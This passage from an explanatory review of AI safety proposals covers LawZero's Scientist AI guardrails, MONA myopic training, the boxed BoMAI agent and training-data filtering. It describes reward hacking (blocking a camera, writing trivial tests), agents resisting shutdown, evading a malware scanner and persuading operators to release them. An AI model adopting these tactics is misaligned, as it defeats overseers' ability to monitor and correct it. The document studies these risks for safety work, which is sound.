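A predictor that reached the posterior exactly would have no hidden agenda, but real training always stops short of that. The main theorem, Theorem 5.26, is about the imperfect predictors along the way. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. For every training step *t*,

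νₜ(*Q* is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step *t*. For the right side, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

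After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its original share, and no original share exceeds R_shell. The average dangerous share over all bands therefore cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell. This proof is clearly valid, so the safety case depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor screens messages for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe illness in 100 users who started out healthy. The predictor might have to approve 100 harmful messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

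Bengio and colleagues stress that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This caveat is important because a neural network gives all its answers from the same weights, so a single flaw, such as treating warm, reassuring language as a sign of safety, could lead a predictor to pass all 10,000 messages. The researchers accept that such a flaw would be dangerous but argue that it must be rare among predictors with the same loss.

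A low starting probability of harmful behavior offers protection only if training contains no signal that leads toward harm, which is why the argument needs consequence invariance. In his 2025 talk, Bengio used Go to show how unlikely skilled behavior is by chance. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. AlphaGo still wins, because its training rewarded winning.

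Training could also favor dangerous predictors by accident. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a more detailed bound for each band:

share of dangerous predictors ≤ exp(*K* + *K*′ + ln *N* − *dΨ*)

The term *dΨ* measures how rare dangerous predictors are among all possible predictors in the band. *K* measures how far the features that guide training happen to point toward the dangerous ones, *K*′ measures how far the random starting settings make them more likely, and *N* counts the different patterns of error that could cause the harm. If *dΨ* is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 100, the bound is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, or practically zero. If *dΨ* is 90 instead, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues expect *dΨ* to far exceed the other terms, but note that it could fall sharply if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

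The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among networks that predict about as well as the trained one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a randomly initialized network could not do much evil, which is true of a typical random network, but such a network cannot do anything useful either. Random networks that predict as well as the trained one are so scarce that nobody could collect a sample of them. The paper proposes testing the assumption by training many predictors, then searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. If researchers found many, R_shell would not be small, though it might still be larger than hoped even if they found none.

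### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, harm from ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If the data gives no hint that a chemical is toxic, an honest predictor will not predict the harm, and the theorem will not count the resulting poisonings. Even a perfect predictor could cause harm through many small steps. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, each stays below a threshold of 0.5. But if the increases add up, they raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the honest posterior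 would be safe over a whole deployment, and they suggest a risk budget spread over many answers as one way to achieve this.

The labeling stage doesn't have a finished algorithm either. The paper lists what the algorithm must do and says it should treat most sources as communication acts by default. When interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested using existing language models for the labeling, Bengio said that was the plan for an early version. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. Deliberate errors would be more worrying, because a false measurement labeled as fact would have more authority than any number of false posts. The paper leaves attacks on the labeling to future work.

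Another gap is that a network may internally represent something it does not report. Researchers call the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer helps because it has to state its hidden causes in ordinary language, where people can question them. Bengio argued in 2025 that such a system might withhold knowledge, but that people could trust its confident answers given enough data and computing. To apply this to uncertain events, users can ask whether the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95, a claim that is either true or false. But beliefs the network cannot put into words would remain out of reach, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem.

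LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion fits the predictor, since errors that hide danger also make it less accurate, but not the guardrail, which makes the system safer by refusing to answer.

### No trained Scientist AI so far

None of the abstracts on LawZero's research page describes a trained Scientist AI. The experiments there test existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the new design. They show that these models can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity, which may be relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

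Bengio described two kinds of experiments. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and relabeled data, measuring deception and ability along the way. LawZero has already found that most of the open models it tried for the second approach scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the new method had made the model less capable.

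The first approach is a fair comparison but uses small models. The second could produce something useful much sooner, but the mathematical safety guarantee applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, so it does not cover the version of Scientist AI that companies are likely to see first.

### Accuracy, cost and time

Heitzig objects that counterfactual forecasts ignore how readers will react. This objection does not apply to Scientist AI, which can answer questions about what would happen if it published a given number. But Scientist AI gives up feedback on its live performance, so it cannot adjust after every wrong forecast as an ordinary forecasting system can. Its developers have to add the error to the dataset and train it again. No experiment has measured how much this reduces accuracy.

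Scientist AI also cannot run experiments on its own. Bengio argues that a good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, so that people or a separate program can choose one and carry it out. These estimates could be very valuable to a chemist deciding between two theories, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models of the same size, because explanations based on causes should hold up better in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition left them little time to consider other methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, but a theorem about safety is not evidence of greater capability. The paper's accuracy claims apply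 in the limit of enough data and computing, and they depend on the predictor converging to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask.

Cost is a more immediate problem. Bengio said in the interview that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Part of the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Bengio considers hundreds of millions enough for a proof of concept, which he hopes will persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. He thinks running costs would be similar to those of today's models, since the design can use the same network architectures and most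 of the same techniques.

That plan needs time as well as money. In the interview, Bengio talked about speeding up the engineering over the next year or two. If companies build far more capable agents in the meantime, LawZero will have to show that its method works at a scale beyond its budget. Bengio accepts that the system may not be ready in time, but thinks the stakes justify trying.

### Guardrail first, agent later

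Bengio's earlier presentations stressed that Scientist AI would not be an agent. By 2026 he acknowledged that customers want agents, and he planned to use the predictor first as a guardrail for the agents that companies already sell. LawZero would later build an agent out of the predictor.

The guardrail works as it did in the tablets example, but it judges actions as well as answers. Before an agent sends an email or changes a file, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the scaffold blocks it if the estimate is too high. Companies already use monitors for this. Some are small classifiers, which a clever agent might fool. Others are full language models that are trained in the same way as the agent and might share its hidden goals. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which he understood to be using its Mythos model to monitor itself. A monitor with different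 training would at least be less likely to go along with the agent's plans.

This arrangement preserves most of the automated labor, because the agent keeps working and people step in only when the guardrail blocks something. The loss depends heavily on the guardrail's false-alarm rate, which LawZero has not published. If the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of steps at random, only about 5% of 300-step tasks would finish uninterrupted.

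Wiblin also estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would double the computing needed, and Bengio called this roughly right. Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio said that a monitor needs less computing than an agent because it specializes in predicting harm, but he also warned that an agent might defeat a less capable monitor. Both may be true, since recognizing a harmful action can be easier than planning one. But recognizing the harm in a long computer program with a hidden flaw could be as hard as writing the code.

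The second stage turns predictions into actions. In context *c*, the scaffold asks about each possible action *a* and chooses one with a high value of

*Q*(the user's goal is met and nobody is harmed | *c*, do(*a*))

Suppose a shop wants to raise its sales next month and could offer a discount, run an email campaign or post fake reviews. The fake reviews might raise sales the most, but they would score badly if deceiving customers counts as harm. The predictor would learn what actions lead to from records of what people and other agents did. It would not need its own trial and error, which is how current agents learn much of their practical skill.

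Wiblin pointed out that people once criticized the proposal because an oracle would be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now treats this as an advantage, provided that the agent keeps the oracle's safety properties.

They might not, because choosing the best-scoring action also favors the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. A person who proposes a handful of actions will probably never find one of these mistakes, but a program that searches through a million harmful options will find about 100. Bengio's remedy is to train one network both to propose actions and to predict harm. The predictor would also estimate how reliable each answer is, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the harm estimate is uncertain. He says the same kind of mathematics gives the agent the same kind of guarantee, but the 2026 paper contains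 no proofs about agents, and LawZero describes agents as current research.

### Whether the assembled system is still non-agentic

The assembled system is an agent by LawZero's definition, because it can act, it is intelligent, and its scaffold favors some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues note that a system can be agentic even when its predictor is not.

In current models, any goals that training has produced are spread through billions of numbers that nobody can read. In the assembled system, people instead write the goal into the scaffold, where they can inspect and change it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a long plan of its own. If the design works, it would make hidden goals much less likely.

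It would not remove the dangers of openly stated goals. A written goal gives an agent the same reasons to resist shutdown and gain control as a hidden one. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, counts both as steps toward almost any goal. If a shutdown at noon would stop the agent from finishing its task, then actions that prevent the shutdown make success more likely, and an honest predictor will report that. The scaffold will then choose one of those actions unless the definition of harm rules it out.

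Much more therefore depends on that definition than in a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They accept an imperfect definition because in their paper it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action would be optimizing against the definition. Bengio responds that the predictor would account for several meanings of "harm" at once, so a doubtful action would get a risk estimate high enough for the guardrail to reject it. This should help with ambiguous cases, though it would also block some harmless but unusual work. It would not help with a kind of harm that none of those meanings includes.

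The guardrail also needs a safe alternative to each action it blocks. A predictor can decline to answer, and the theorem assumes that declining is the cautious choice. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records cannot safely stop at just any point, so its developers would need to give it a safe way to pause or undo the work.

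## Myopic training, which rewards only the next step

Myopic training leaves an agent free to act but rewards each step only for its immediate result. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by resisting shutdown to pursue a later goal, or by preparing for any other distant payoff.

### Ordinary and myopic objectives

*MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, uses a game that Armstrong first described in 2015. The agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid and can push two boxes. Its designers want it to push one box into a hole in the corner. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each move loses 0.01 points, and the game lasts at most 50 moves. The agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with one box, which lets it push both into the hole.

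Suppose honest play takes 10 moves and cheating takes 25. Honest play then earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 points, and cheating earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximizes the expected sum of all rewards from that step to the last one, *T*:

E[*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ*r*_T]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When they count fully (γ = 1), cheating earns a reward of 1.75, compared with 0.90 for not cheating. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but training credits that step with the reward for the second box it makes possible.

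A myopic agent maximizes only the reward for the next action:

*r*ᵢ

Rewarding only the next step is the same as setting γ to 0. Blocking the camera then brings only a penalty of 0.01, so training does not encourage it. But every move toward the hole also brings a penalty of 0.01 until the one that pushes the box in. The agent has no reason to prefer those moves to any others, and it rarely learns to play.

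### How MONA adds foresight

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gets its foresight from an overseer. The overseer forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and this forecast, *A*ᵢ, becomes part of the step's reward. The agent maximizes

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or an AI that follows written principles. It can ask the agent to explain the step and spend weeks researching the likely consequences, because this happens in training. But it must not base its approval on what the step actually led to.

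In the game, the approval for a move is the number of points an honest player could still earn from the new position. A move that leaves an honest player five moves from finishing gets an approval of 0.95, while a move toward the camera that leaves the player seven moves from finishing gets 0.93. Both moves carry the same 0.01 penalty, so the agent makes the first one, and the 1.75 points for cheating don't affect its choice.

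Developers already use process supervision, which rewards individual steps of a model's work. But if training adds up those rewards over the whole episode, it can still reinforce an early step for setting up a later cheat. MONA prevents this by keeping later rewards from influencing what the agent learns about earlier steps.

Farquhar and colleagues call a cheat multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. One example is blocking the camera and then pushing in a second box. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the incentive to set up such cheats. An ordinary agent choosing an action could increase its total reward by controlling any later state or reward in the episode, but a MONA agent could gain only by controlling the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces the causal paths from the action to the rewards that count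 toward the objective, some of which run through later states in ordinary training but none of which do in MONA.

The theorem still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. It also describes what training rewards, and the trained network may not behave accordingly.

### The programming and gridworld experiments

In the programming experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method with ten random seeds. Myopic and ordinary training used the same rewards, but only ordinary training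 let the code's score affect how the model learned to write tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better code. By about 500, the ordinary version was cheating heavily. When a problem asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, and the code passed all of them. The MONA version called Python's sorting function. The ordinary version earned more reward in training, but the MONA version did better on high-quality tests that neither version had seen.

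The experiment shows that MONA can prevent this kind of cheating even when the overseer can't detect it. It gives little evidence of how often such cheating occurs in normal work, because the researchers designed the task to bring it out. They also had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer", since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much with training.

In the camera game, an agent that planned one step ahead did not cheat, but agents that planned further ahead did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but even with large errors, at least one planning horizon gave good play without cheating. The agent could safely plan further ahead when it needed more boxes to block the camera. Outside a toy game, a developer would not know how many steps the easiest cheat takes and would have to guess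 cautiously.

The researchers also trained neural networks on the game, with ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their released data:

| Training | Cheated | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another test, the network always cheated at first and MONA trained it to stop, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the cheat. In a third environment, a language model reviewing loan applications also cheated over multiple steps under ordinary training but not under MONA.

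### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on outcomes. After the model's first step, they had a separate, frozen model finish the task and used the resulting score as approval for the first step. The model in training learned to write first steps that led the frozen model to cheat. Its training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on the later reward.

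The overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they could not carry out. The main experiments used a looser rule: the overseer estimates how useful the step will be if the agent continues. A prediction market might forecast this better, but its traders could notice that a hidden cheat will raise the final score and bid higher because of it. The overseer would then reward the cheat without knowing it was there. If the overseer runs the whole task and rewards the final result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

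In the gridworld and one of the theoretical results, the approval comes from a perfect forecast, which no real overseer can provide. Heath replaced the forecast with two simple classifiers that estimate the chances of intended play and of cheating. The best version never cheated but played as intended only 11.9% of the time. That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. The training runs also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. Longer training could improve the agent's play, bring back the cheating, or both.

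### The overseer's understanding as a ceiling

A MONA agent will not learn strategies that its overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given the move little approval, so MONA would probably never have taught it. Ordinary training works well in Go because the score is perfectly reliable. But if a baffling plan for a company's long-term strategy scored well, nobody could be sure whether it was brilliant or had exploited a flaw in the score.

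An agent trained this way can outperform its overseer, because the overseer only has to recognize a good step, which is often easier than thinking of one. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the next position, the agent performs at least as well as the expert, because it can choose the best available step each time, while the expert might choose a worse one. With perfect approval, the agent performs as well as possible. It can also work faster than its overseer, or propose a new idea and explain why it should work.

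*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition for when rewarding steps leads to the best outcome. The actions that earn the most reward over the remaining steps must also be best for the final result. A score based only on the latest information can fail to meet this condition. For example, a blood test may look normal alone but alarming beside last month's result, so an overseer who sees only the latest test would approve the wrong treatment. MONA's overseer can avoid this mistake by looking at the whole history.

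MONA needs an overseer only in training, so the finished agent can work without anyone approving each step, which saves the hours of review that a tool AI requires. The safety tax is mainly lost capability, along with the work of judging many training steps.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually notice and correct reward hacking. The researchers advised better monitoring first, but warned that training an agent against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection. In their example, an agent meant to earn money online discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, so ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code until the scanner misses it. MONA would not teach this, because compressing the code would not look more useful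 to the overseer.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) did not test MONA but found a related problem in a more practical task. Its model handled requests for prescription refills and had first learned a safety procedure from examples. Further training on the final reward cut the average number of questions it asked from 2.8 to 1.3, because asking fewer questions was the easiest way to raise that reward. A variant that divided credit among the steps still reduced the average to 1.6. An overseer who valued each safety question might have preserved the procedure, but only if they understood why the questions mattered.

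In a comment on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, a reader asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn to impress its judges without getting much done. One of the researchers replied that a weak agent would more likely be somewhat inefficient. For example, if the overseer mistakenly approved clicking "Menu" while the agent was booking a table, the overseer could approve going back on the next step. The researcher also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, saying this seemed safe and would prevent many simple errors. Nobody on the team tested this, and the core team has since moved on to other work.

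### Cheating in one step and goals from elsewhere

MONA does nothing to stop cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This did not raise its total reward, but only because such code was long and the reward penalized length. A chatbot that earns approval by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is also cheating in one step.

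*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that learned to exploit the system that scored its replies, even when training covered only one reply at a time. One of its tricks was to pack several questions into a reply. Some of the same tricks appeared when the model trained on whole conversations.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheats are easier to detect and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, provided that each step is small. A reviewer can judge a click fairly easily, but a 5,000-line program written in one step could hide a great deal. The researchers advise making each step clearly too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm. For a far more capable system, that might require extremely short steps, and nobody knows how short.

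MONA also does not remove goals that a model acquired elsewhere. A language model may already have learned long-term goals by imitating people, as LawZero argues, or it may receive one in its prompt. Such a model could choose steps that look good to the overseer and also advance its own plan. MONA does not reward the plan, but it might not eliminate it if the steps earn high approval. Even without such a goal, the agent could happen to follow a harmful plan in which each step looks best to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

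### The boxed myopic agent

Myopia can cover a whole episode instead of a single step. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent called BoMAI, or boxed myopic artificial intelligence. It can plan as far ahead as it likes within an episode but maximizes only that episode's reward. An episode works like this:

1. A human operator enters a room with the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave the room.
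2. The agent displays text on a screen. The operator types responses and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. Any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.
4. The operator leaves. What the agent wrote can now affect the outside world, but the episode's rewards are already fixed.

An ordinary agent in the room could gain by persuading the operator to release it, since it might then take control of its future rewards. BoMAI would gain nothing from this. If it persuaded the operator to leave with ten steps remaining, it could lose up to 10 points, and nothing the operator did outside could restore them.

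Both the sealed room and the myopia are necessary. Even a myopic agent could pay someone to threaten the operator before the episode ended if it had an internet connection. An agent in a sealed room could still use one episode to arrange higher rewards in later ones if it weren't myopic.

The agent also has to learn that outside influence is useless. Its rewards are stored in a computer's memory, so it might suspect that someone could change them after the episode and that the changed numbers would count. Cohen and colleagues therefore make it favor explanations of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is less than 1. If β is 0.1, six extra cells cut the weight to a millionth. They assume that an accurate explanation needs more memory if it gives the agent a reason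 to influence the outside world, because such an explanation has to keep track of that world while the door is shut.

They prove that, under this assumption, the agent will probably settle in the long run on explanations that give it no reason to seek outside power, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. For the period before it settles, they have only an informal argument that, before the agent knew enough about the world to make elaborate plans, it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

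They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes, but less and less often. But the proof requires the agent to consider so many possible explanations of the world, including the true one, that no computer could run the algorithm. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same limitation. In it, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter say they hope developers can later add the same safety features to a practical system.

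Such a system could write proofs, computer programs and research proposals from material the operator brought in. It could not run a laboratory, answer customers or keep a website working, because those jobs need contact with the outside world during the episode. It would also occupy an operator for the whole episode, unless a program could score the task.

The operator's understanding would also limit the agent. If the agent proposed a cancer treatment, the operator would have to reward the proposal before anyone could test it. The agent would therefore learn to be convincing, and it would be correct only as far as the operator could tell correct proposals from convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when a proposal fails in the outside world, a better-informed team should return and ask the agent for the strongest argument against its next proposal. This could make the operators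 better judges over time, but people would have to carry out every test between episodes.

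## Removing knowledge from a general model

A myopic agent may still know how to make a virus more infectious, or how its developers check for deception. Developers could instead keep a model ignorant of chosen subjects by removing text about them from its training data. Unlike a system built for one domain, the model would still learn everything else.

Today developers mostly try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. They train it to refuse dangerous questions, or they use *unlearning* methods, which alter a finished model so that it no longer gives certain information. Neither approach reliably erases the knowledge. This matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and train further and the developer cannot recall. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training can undo the existing safeguards. Such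 training could not recover knowledge that the model had never learned.

### Dangerous subjects and self-knowledge

Developers might want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as techniques for modifying pathogens, to prevent misuse. Testing the model on that subject can show fairly well whether the removal worked.

Developers might also want to remove knowledge of AI itself, including how they train, test and monitor models, to prevent scheming. To hide a bad goal until release, a model needs detailed situational awareness. It has to know that its developers would change it or switch it off if they found out, what they regard as good behavior, and how a test differs from real use. If they can inspect its internal activity, it also needs to know roughly how that works. A model could hardly deduce all this from unrelated text, such as novels and cookery websites.

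Removing a general model's knowledge of AI might do little harm to its other abilities, because much of the most detailed writing on the subject is in a few places, mainly AI safety forums and archives of machine learning papers, which are a tiny part of a training set of trillions of words. But technical papers may improve a model's general reasoning out of proportion to their volume. AI is also discussed in newspapers, films and company reports, so a thorough filter has to remove far more than a few websites.

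### Filtering out documents about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and used fairly harmless facts about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in. Their full filter has three steps:

1. An existing language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
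2. A simple text search passes every training document that contains fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of documents pass.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers trained partly on examples labeled by experts, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem too close to the subject.

The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computing as training the model, because it had to check only the documents that the text search had flagged. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. This certainly removed some harmless biology too. In one version, they used the classifier for the final stage and kept about half of the flagged documents.

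The standard multiple-choice exam can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or the 53 subjects outside biology and medicine in a broad academic test.

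The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, or about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not teach the filtered models the subject, but it quickly disabled *circuit breaking*, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up.

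The models had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, so 300 million is not much more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect good training text to be harder to get. Producing the exam and its matching documents for a harmless stand-in cost over $200,000. Nobody has measured how much effort a dangerous collection would take.

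The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping that real biology would be even harder to teach to a misinformed model than to an ignorant one. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised exam scores. They suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

These results are good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model. They are weaker evidence that filtering can prevent harm, because the exam tests recall, and even the unfiltered model scored only just above 50% on the standard version. Helping someone in a laboratory also takes planning and troubleshooting, which a model could learn from harmless subjects.

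### Filtering out single words

Removing whole documents is crude. If a news report about a war contains two sentences about a parasite, the filter must either drop the whole report or keep those sentences. Short passages matter because a model can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases occasionally quoted in its English training documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology, the most closely related field. They labeled examples using internal features of an existing model that respond to medical text, then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease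 or to a computer program. In the stricter of their two methods, a blank placeholder replaces each token the classifier marks as medical, and the model is not trained to predict the placeholder.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. The answers they wrote to medical questions were often fluent but wrong. One response to a user described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

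An ordinary model can match the largest model filtered with placeholders at predicting medical text using only 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents are filtered out instead, it needs about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size, which is encouraging because companies sell much larger models.

Rathi and Radford separately measured how much training a filtered model needs to learn medicine afterwards, by training models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The version with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, and the version trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. Larger models needed less text to catch up, relative to their original training. Both ratios are far smaller than the factor of 7,000, which does not measure relearning.

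A model without medical knowledge should ideally decline medical questions instead of inventing symptoms. After a little training to refuse such questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with placeholders did better because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. Consistent with this, filtered models are poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could probably not train one to discuss one subject and refuse the other.

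Filtering also depends on the classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers added random errors, even a small increase made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this lowers performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

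### Filtering out text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI from training data to test whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so many stories in which AIs do. Their filter looked for terms about AI in general and for sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the data in the main stage of training, and they replaced the flagged text with repeats of other documents. They also trained a model on unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face serious temptations and behave well.

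Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and answered 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or secretly passing the model's own values to a successor. The invented documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not the situations in questions drawn from textbooks. The benchmark scores below are averages over seven ordinary tests, which the models took after further training as assistants.

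| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

With almost a tenth of the data removed, the model scored about one point lower on the benchmarks. Even that difference may be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues could not repeat the training runs, which each took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of spelling and characters, which has no obvious connection with AI.

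The effect on behavior is harder to interpret because the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choices, which shows little consistent preference. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, perhaps because the filtered training data didn't cover the considerations in the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works much better on biology because facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents. A model can pick up a tendency, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, almost anywhere, without precise knowledge. Other teams filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke, even after safety training. If this explanation is right, filtering might hide the details of a monitoring system from a model but would be a poor way to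 give it good motives.

We can't tell from Tice and colleagues' questions whether their filtered model had less situational awareness, because each question describes the situation, the prompt tells the model that it is an AI, and they designed the filter to leave in basic knowledge about AI. The experiment supports the claim that removing text about AI does little harm to a model's capabilities, but not that it would stop a model from recognizing a test. Rathi and Radford expect their method to extend to text about evaluations and monitoring, but they did not try it.

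### Working out the missing facts

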